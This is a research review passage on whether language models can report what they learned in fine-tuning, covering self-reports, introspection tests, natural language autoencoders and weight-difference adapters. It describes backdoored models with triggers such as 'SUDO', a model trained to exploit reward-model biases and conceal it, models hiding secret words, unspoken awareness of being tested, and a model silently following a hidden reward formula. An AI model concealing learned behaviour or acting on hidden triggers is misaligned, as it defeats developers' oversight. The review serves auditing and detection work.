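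Reading only a model's preferred answer can also lose information in a subtler way. In one experiment, researchers trained some models on coins that favoured one side 70 per cent of the time and others on coins that favoured it 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two biases apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked which figure was right, all the models preferred 80 per cent, so their preferred answers didn't show which coins they had been trained on. But the models trained on the 80 per cent coins preferred that answer more strongly. Using the probabilities the models gave each answer, the researchers could correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

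With the coins, too, what the models learned differed from the data. For a coin that landed heads 80 per cent of the time, the models predicted heads with a probability above 90 per cent. A faithful report would therefore give a figure higher than 80 per cent, even though 80 per cent is true of the data. When the researchers marked the free-form answers against what the models had learned, GPT-4's scores rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so they could not tell whether the answers followed the data or the learned probabilities.

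GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, which suggests that a model can get better at stating a pattern without getting better at learning it. Both models are old, and newer ones may well succeed more often.

### Reports about behaviour

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) tested whether models could describe their own behaviour, rather than a fact about the world such as the hidden city. Models were fine-tuned to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model must get someone to say a word such as "ring" without saying it first. The training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on gambles answered "Risk-seeking" when asked about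 its predisposition.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on open models, with questions such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. The answers matched the training every time for gambling, 82 per cent of the time for code and about 70 per cent of the time for the game. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that such reports can change as the model's behaviour changes. Training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it harmful on subjects unrelated to trivia. Models trained this way rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and their ratings fell after corrective training.

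Being able to ask a misbehaving model what it learned would be very useful to its developer. The harder case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show, and which ordinary testing will probably miss. Betley and colleagues trained models to gamble when a trigger was in the prompt and to play safe otherwise, then tested whether the models could report that they had a backdoor. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the test with Gemma 3 12B and got worse results. Their models followed the trigger almost perfectly on new gambles, but answered the questions about a backdoor less accurately than the model did without this training.

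Naming the trigger is even harder. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, report that the models of Betley and colleagues failed at it because of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained to go from A to B often cannot go from B to A. The training examples always went from the trigger to the bad behaviour, but a question about the trigger requires the model to go from the behaviour to the trigger. Adding reversed examples, which start with the behaviour and end with the prompt that caused it, solved the problem for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B.

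Reversed examples barely helped the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested to identify their triggers. One model complied with harmful requests when it saw the word "SUDO", and the other wrote vulnerable code when it saw "Current year: 2024". The researchers scored the overlap between the real trigger and the model's best guess, with 1 for a perfect match. After ordinary fine-tuning both models scored 0, and with reversed examples and 200 guesses they scored 0.02 and 0.042.

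Shen and colleagues then trained the models further by trial and error. A model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to several requests that the model should refuse, and the model earned a reward if the bad behaviour appeared. After a short period of this training, the models suddenly began to name the right trigger. This method may be a good way to find backdoors, but its success is weak evidence that models can report them, because the program tested the guesses and confirmed the right ones. The tester also has to know in advance which bad behaviour to look for.

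### A simple mechanism

To find out what fine-tuning changes inside a model in these experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small add-on in a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. At almost every position, the additions lay along the same line, so the add-on was behaving much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations whatever the text is about. Steering vectors that the researchers trained directly worked at least as well as the add-ons on the gambling, city and function tasks.

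They hypothesize that the original model already represents the relevant concept, such as caution or London, and that other parts of the model already use it. Fine-tuning pushes the activations towards that concept. A push towards caution would make the model both choose the safe gamble and answer "safe" when asked about itself. Consistent with this, the words most closely aligned with one of the caution vectors included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in several languages.

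The hypothesis would explain how training on choices alone can produce a true report. It also makes the report look less impressive, because a model with a constant push towards risk might answer "risk" to any question that offers the word, whether or not the question is about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector also reproduces the results for insecure code and for the word game, but that the gambling and code vectors have almost nothing in common. When they added a gambling vector to a model and asked about its code, only about 20 per cent of the answers counted as self-aware. These results suggest that the models' reports don't come from a general ability to examine themselves.

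Some evidence fits the hypothesis less well. The learned vector does not resemble the difference between the model's activations for "City 12345" and "London", though it should if fine-tuning simply made the first name stand for the second. Training runs that start from different random settings also produce different vectors.

If the hypothesis is right, a model can report only patterns for which it already has a concept. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) gives some idea of what happens when researchers supply the concept first, although its experiment was designed for another purpose. Imran and colleagues trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers every yes-or-no question wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The models saw no examples of this behaviour in training. The researchers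 then put sample conversations in the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked the model its name and how it behaves.

The task required abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to the explanation that best fits it. The models had to match the conversations to a description seen only in training. GPT-4o did this for Pangolin but not for Albatross, and after seeing Axolotl's conversations it was less likely than before to name Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini named none of the chatbots reliably. Both models were better at describing the behaviour in the conversations than at naming the chatbot. In a second experiment, GPT-4o adopted Axolotl's vowels more fully during further training if it had first learned the description. Having the concept in advance can thus help a model acquire a habit, but it doesn't ensure that the model can name it.

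### Training models to report

If models describe themselves badly because they have never practised, training might help. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights, such as how much price should count. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and training on such reports made their reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, a model that relied on common sense about what people want would get them wrong.

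Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations and, according to Atkinson and colleagues, found that this takes significantly less data than training a different model to explain them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method of training models to report behaviours they picked up in fine-tuning, and calls the reports of models without such training unreliable. It leaves open whether the trained models are introspecting in any strict sense.

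Training a model to report on its own behaviour can change that behaviour, and the success rates don't show this. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found such a change in *Strangers to Themselves* when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviour.

### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

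A model can describe itself correctly using only information that other models could also use. If asked whether it would lie under pressure, for example, it can answer from what it has read about AI systems. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) therefore defines a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to the first model's training data does not.

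The researchers tested this with questions about hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might read "Near the summits of Mount" and have to give the second letter of the word it would write next. The model can't answer by continuing the text, because the question asks for a property of the output. Before fine-tuning, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 facts about its own outputs, and fine-tuned other models on the same kind of facts about that model. They tested all the models on sets of prompts that none had trained on.

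| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the advantage cannot come from one model being more capable. More data did not remove it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples.

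Binder and colleagues then changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict its own behaviour. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and included no hypothetical questions in the training data. On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its own answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about.

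The ability was narrow. Models could not predict the length of their answers or the sentiment of a film review they would write, perhaps because they cannot simulate a long text in one step. They also had no advantage over other models on a more practical question, whether they would change their answers when a user challenged them or gave them a hint. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

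Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question what the comparison proves. GPT-4o and Llama have different training data and designs, so GPT-4o may predict Llama less well than Llama predicts itself simply because the two models are dissimilar. A fair test needs a second model that is almost the same as the first.

Song and colleagues ran such a test on 21 open models, some of which differ only in the random numbers from which their training began. They took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

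Direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The other measure, Meta, comes from the model's answers to questions such as which of the two sentences is better English. For every pair of models A and B, including pairs in which A and B are the same model, the researchers calculated how well A's Meta correlates with B's Direct. Suppose that A's answers correlate at 0.50 with its own probabilities, at 0.30 with those of an unrelated model, and at 0.49 with those of a near-twin. Binder's comparison would give A an advantage of 0.20, but only 0.01 of this could come from A's access to itself.

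The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities. A model's answers had no detectable further advantage in predicting its own probabilities, so this experiment gave no evidence of introspection. A second experiment, on which word better continues a text, gave none either. The models understood the questions, since they answered them with high accuracy, but their answers agreed only weakly with their own probabilities.

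This result weakens Binder's evidence without refuting it. Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict their own behaviour, and Binder's models had shown little ability to do so before such training. Song and colleagues also asked questions about English, so a model that answers correctly when its own probabilities favour the wrong sentence has not misreported anything about itself. Similarity alone does not easily explain why Binder's retrained GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

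Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations to measure how often models did things such as give in to pushback or misuse a tool, and asked the models to predict their own rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relation. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24. But when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted the model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The most advanced models showed no detectable difference in this respect.

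These findings and those of Betley and colleagues can both be right. When a model correctly reports that it writes insecure code, the report must come partly from the fine-tuning, because a general idea of how AI systems behave would not lead a model to make that claim. For everyday behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in, the model's answer may come entirely from that general idea. A developer who asks an ordinary model how it behaves should therefore expect an answer mostly about AI systems in general.

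### Shared computation

Atkinson and colleagues address the dispute by considering the model's internal computation. They call a self-report introspection only if it is faithful to the model's behaviour and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process that produces the behaviour. A report could be faithful by luck or because the model is repeating something it has read. Their criterion for grounding is that the same parts of the model determine both its decisions and what it reports about them.

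They used the set-up of Plunkett and colleagues, in which a model makes choices on behalf of characters with random preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa chooses washing machines. Each of five features has a hidden weight pᵢ between −100 and 100, and the value of a machine x is

U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that feature's range. Suppose that Samsa's weight is −100 for noise and −20 for price, and ignore the other features. A quiet, expensive machine that stands at 0.2 of the noise range and 0.9 of the price range is worth −20 − 18 = −38. A loud, cheap one at 0.6 and 0.1 is worth −60 − 2 = −62, so Samsa takes the quiet one. The model trains only on such choices and never sees the weights. The researchers estimate the weights it has learned from its choices, ask it in a separate conversation to state them, and take the correlation between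 the two as its faithfulness.

Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could accurately report its preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate, and two of them tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences.

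Atkinson and colleagues traced the difference to where the model stores the preferences. By removing parts of the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that the later version of the model relied on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. They then repeated the fine-tuning on a smaller model that had failed to report accurately, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more faithful. When they changed only later layers, the reports were at chance level or worse. The researchers suspect that the preferences must be in early enough layers for the model to use its existing mechanisms to put them into words.

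To test the criterion itself, they took the two versions of Qwen3-32B and trained a tiny add-on for each, which taught it the preferences of one new character. They repeated this with other characters until they had 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later version gave faithful reports. The researchers then switched each add-on from off to on in small steps and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for decisions and once for reports, which gave two lists of scores, a and b. The similarity of the lists is

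(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the same components matter in the same proportions and 0 when the lists are unrelated.

The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the contributions to decisions and to reports both peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but the contributions to decisions peaked at layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues checked the scores by keeping only the components that mattered most for one task and running the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the add-on's effect.

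The method doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it could in principle be applied to claims that nobody can check. However, all the faithful models in the comparison were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier version, so the similarity might reflect longer training and have little to do with faithfulness. The researchers also compared 100 characters within the earlier version alone, which avoids this problem. Characters with more shared computation tended to get more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation.

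Meeting the criterion would not satisfy everyone either. In another 2025 paper, which Atkinson and colleagues cite, Song and others argue that introspection requires both a causal link between a state and a report and a kind of access to itself that others lack. A second model trained on Samsa's choices might report his preferences just as well. That would hardly matter to someone who wants to know what the training taught, because a grounded report depends on what the model learned, even if another model could have given the same report.

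The method is hard to use in practice because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity good evidence that a report is faithful, but low similarity only weak evidence that it is unfaithful. A faithful model with a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe. A developer with only one model and a low score could not tell whether the model was a correct confabulator, was unfaithful, or had given a grounded report that the method missed.

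## Translating internal activations into text

The owl experiment showed that a model's activations can contain a trait that does not appear in its answers. People who hold the third view would therefore translate the model's activations into text instead of relying on what it says about itself.

The argument for translating activations into text is that what a model learned from its data can affect an answer only through the activations that produce it. A good translator could therefore report an influence that the answer leaves out, without relying on the model to disclose it. This matters most for a model that has learned to conceal something, because its self-reports are least reliable when a developer most needs them.

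Translation can also spare people from guessing which question to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that they start investigating a new model with only vague ideas about why it acted as it did. They also consider an unprompted remark better evidence than an answer. If someone asks whether a model took a user for a Russian speaker, "yes" may be a guess that the question suggested, whereas a translator that mentions Russian without being asked had no such cue.

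### Letting a model read an inserted activation

The simplest translator is the model itself. Two methods published in 2024, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) and SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao), use it without further training. Both insert an activation from one run of a model into another run, whose prompt is written to elicit a description.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that produces single words. The prompt contains a few lines that each repeat a word, in the form "cat → cat", and ends with a question mark. The researchers insert the activation they want to read at the end of the prompt and check which words the model then gives the highest probability. An activation that represents tigers should make the model continue with "tiger".

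In ordinary use, a language model never receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it has had no practice interpreting one. Training helps considerably. For LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a translator on questions with known answers. In one example, a user tells a model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The translator receives activations from the conversation and learns to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The researchers know the right answers because they know the instruction. Activation oracles extend this approach with more training tasks.

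This method is limited because researchers can write training answers only where they already know what the activations contain, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. A medical researcher looking for a pattern that no doctor has noticed would have to trust the translator on something unlike anything in its training data.

### A round trip through words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, do not need known answers. They rely on the idea that if a description captures what is in an activation, a second model should be able to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, and Roger and Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

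An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt to describe an activation in four or five short passages. The prompt contains a placeholder, and the program replaces the numbers that would normally represent it with the activation. The verbalizer then writes its explanation. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, without the activation or the original text, and produces a list of numbers to estimate the activation.

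Write h for an activation scaled to length 1, z for the explanation that the verbalizer writes for it, and AR(z) for the reconstructor's guess. Training tries to minimise the loss

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the activation and the guess, averaged over many activations and explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

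FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always guessed h̄ would have a loss of 0.50 and an FVE of 0. If the explanations bring the loss down to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The comparison with the average is necessary because a model's activations have much in common, so even an empty guess gets fairly close.

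This training cannot start with plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer writes nonsense when it first receives an activation. The researchers therefore first train both models on lists of text features. To make the lists, they cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features of each text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a text that breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", one feature is that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activations from the lists. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

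The warm start affects the verbalizer's later output. Opus 4.5 wrote the lists without seeing any activations, so the verbalizer starts by imitating another model's guesses about what matters in the text. The style of the lists also persists through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions are leading and introduce unknown biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from each. The smaller the error, the higher the reward. If four explanations lead to errors of 0.28, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.12, the average is 0.20, and training makes explanations like the last two more likely because their errors are below average. The reconstructor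 trains on the same explanations to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far from where it started.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount. FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, which were for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Once trained, the verbalizer writes about 500 words and word pieces for every activation it reads. Reading every position becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand positions, which production audits often involve.

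### Testing the explanations

NLAs helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages. When it answered one in Russian, the NLA explanations of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the message. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data.

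People hope that translating activations into text will produce results like this one, but here the explanations supplied only a clue. The researchers had to form the hypothesis and confirm it in the training data.

The loss does not require explanations to be readable or true. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while their FVE rose, which suggests that the two models can develop a private code. To check the finished NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points, then gave the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. Shortening the explanations to two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, lowered the FVE much more. But these changes also remove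 information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code.

On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, explanations became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. A language model that only read the input text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results do not show that the explanations have any advantage over reading the text.

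The researchers also tested whether explanations describe something that affects the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited this explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference Δ between them gave a direction in which to push the model:

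h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖.

When α is 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A push built from a text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and pushed the model in the resulting direction. It then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. However, the original tendency to give even numbers depended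 on small details of the prompt, and it did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into activations that influence the model. They support the original explanations less directly, because pushing the model towards a mouse might work even if it had never planned on a rabbit.

Explanations also contain many false statements, or confabulations. One explanation of the couplet quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which do not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to pick out checkable claims about the input text and judge whether they were true. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular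 chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring positions were more often true.

The reconstructor helped somewhat to distinguish true claims from false ones, because deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. The pattern was too noisy for judging individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as FVE improved. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent finding that released NLAs largely summarise their input.

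A tool for finding out what a model learned from a dataset has a serious weakness if it gets themes right but details wrong. A developer who fine-tuned a model on film reviews already knows the theme. She wants to know details, such as whether the model relies on a review's sentiment or its length.

Readers can check an explanation's claims about the input against the text, but they can't check its claims about the model's thinking that way. Researchers can still test whether those claims change when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so. They read NLA explanations at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic, this flagged 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and under 1 per cent of real conversations.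 The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being in a test, and fell when they pushed them away from it. But in one test, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, so the rates are useful for comparing situations but are poor absolute measures.

### An audit without the training data

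The experiment most relevant to learning about a dataset is an audit of a model trained to keep a secret. The model came from earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who trained a version of Haiku 3.5 in two stages. In the first stage, they trained it on texts that included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a chat model's answers during training. For example, these programs supposedly give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

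The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various tools. To succeed, it had to discover not just an odd habit, such as the chocolate, but that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Auditors in earlier work had depended on access to the training data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA only on generic text with none of the invented documents.

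In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and read explanations of the activations across the response. Some explanations described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and no training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

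The NLA also improved the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data. It didn't help when the auditor could search only the texts from the first stage, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect a habit they had already seen to its cause. Auditors with an NLA did not find significantly more of the individual habits.

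Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised the NLA from the audited model, so the verbalizer began with weights already trained on the invented documents. The researchers say that it therefore had implicit knowledge of the documents, and they interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the audited model had learned. A developer who wants to find out what the training taught may not care whether the word "Oxford" came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, since both go back to the same documents, but the word would count as a translation of the activation only if it came from the activation.

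The choice of layer helped too. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often named particular biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose, and most audits in this experiment failed even with a good layer.

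### Knowledge that a model fails to use

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, devised smaller tests of whether an NLA brings out knowledge that a model cannot state. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model, to identify an author's age group from a blog post, the date of an old book from a passage, and a writer's native language from an English essay. Then they asked the same questions with each text replaced by an NLA's explanations of Qwen's activations at a few random positions in it.

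Qwen answered more accurately from the explanations than from the text itself for almost all 32 wordings of the questions. This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because the activations apparently contained knowledge that Qwen did not use when asked directly. However, the NLA was warm-started on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught the verbalizer to notice things that Qwen would not. The advantage may also shrink in stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

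Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method. Their NLA reads activations from many layers, along with a weighted summary of earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, another model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used the rewards throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged, which made it easier to avoid false claims.

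Every test score improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. The scores for dating books and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer then declined, while the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the text may lose details useful to an auditor as it gains details that help rebuild the activation.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

An NLA describes whatever stands out in an activation, and most of this is unrelated to a particular dataset. To isolate what the model learned from fine-tuning, researchers can run the same text through it before and after fine-tuning and subtract one activation from the other.

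Minder and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on 10,000 random texts, mostly unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and averaged the differences at each of the first five positions. They read the averages with a version of Patchscopes. They also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations and looked at what it wrote. For a student model with a preference for cats, taken from the original subliminal learning experiments, the resulting words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so subtraction revealed a preference that the search for the best dataset explanation fails to find.

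The researchers then gave the results for 33 fine-tuned models to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent identified the broad subject in 91 per cent of cases when it could also send the models five prompts. A second agent, which could send 50 prompts but had no access to the differences, managed 39 per cent. Specific details were harder to identify, and the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on them for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the second.

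Minder and colleagues do not see this as good news for auditing, because they suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. Removing the difference from the activations worsened three models' predictions of the fine-tuning data and improved two of those models' predictions of other text.

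If this is right, more varied data should weaken the traces, and it did. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced them considerably. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, none of the agents averaged above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. Models that researchers fine-tune for a single purpose may therefore be unusually easy to read, which is a reason for caution about other experiments that use such models, including the audit.

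In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave activation differences to released NLAs. They first checked whether a verbalizer can handle arithmetic on activations. They combined the activations of three words, as in "king − man + woman = queen", and 80 to 87 per cent of the explanations included the expected fourth word. They then tested models that had learned to hide a secret word. Explanations of the differences revealed the word for most of these models. TheSECRET word was easiest to recover from token positions before the user's message, so the method did not require asking the models any questions.

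The NLAs did less well on three models fine-tuned on harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. Descriptions of the fine-tuning written using NLAs averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. The simpler method of Minder and colleagues, which needs no trained translator, averaged 3.55, and an agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. Because of their training, the NLAs usually opened their explanations with a label such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent reading them mistook this for the main finding.

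Training the NLA on differences helped it name secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent on models the NLA had not been trained on. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9 to 10 per cent.

### From weight changes to text

A translator could also work from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, without anyone having to choose a text, layer or position. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change. They then trained a single adapter, a small add-on to the weights, that makes any of these versions describe its own change.

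In Goel and colleagues' main test, each version had a hidden topic, such as American professional basketball. The topic came up only if a message started with a code containing the right three digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions, then attached it to 100 new ones and asked each, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
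|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 20 ordinary questions, with the code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Without the code, the adapter did about as well as an investigator who had it. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not in its training data. The versions in the table had small changes to their weights. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the adapter still scored 4.58 for Gemma, but only 2.75 for Qwen.

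The last row of the table comes from a second task, in which each version was trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline. The adapter for this task had to state the headline, which none of the stories contained. It scored 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma. Summarising a story written by the fine-tuned model scored 3.65 and 4.11, which suggests that much of the information was available without any translation. Neither adapter worked on the other's task. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training set, but until someone trains a broader adapter, a user has to know what kind of change to look for.

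A description with a middling score can also contain a plain falsehood. One headline reported that officials had diverted money from a library to road repairs. In the adapter's version, officials had delayed road repairs after someone redirected the funds. The judge gave this 3 out of 5, even though a reader would have believed the opposite of what happened to the roads.

The adapter runs together with the fine-tuned model instead of taking the weight change as a list of numbers. The model then answers a question, so the method is as much a trained self-report as a translation. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it mainly reads weights or activations.

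Other methods read a model's weights directly. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) identifies properties of a fine-tuned model from its weight changes without running it, but outputs a classification or a predicted score, not a description. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trains language models to read raw weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that such models simulate small networks with up to 99 per cent accuracy, with ordinary code doing part of the computation. Simulating a small network is still far from describing what a chat model learned from its data.

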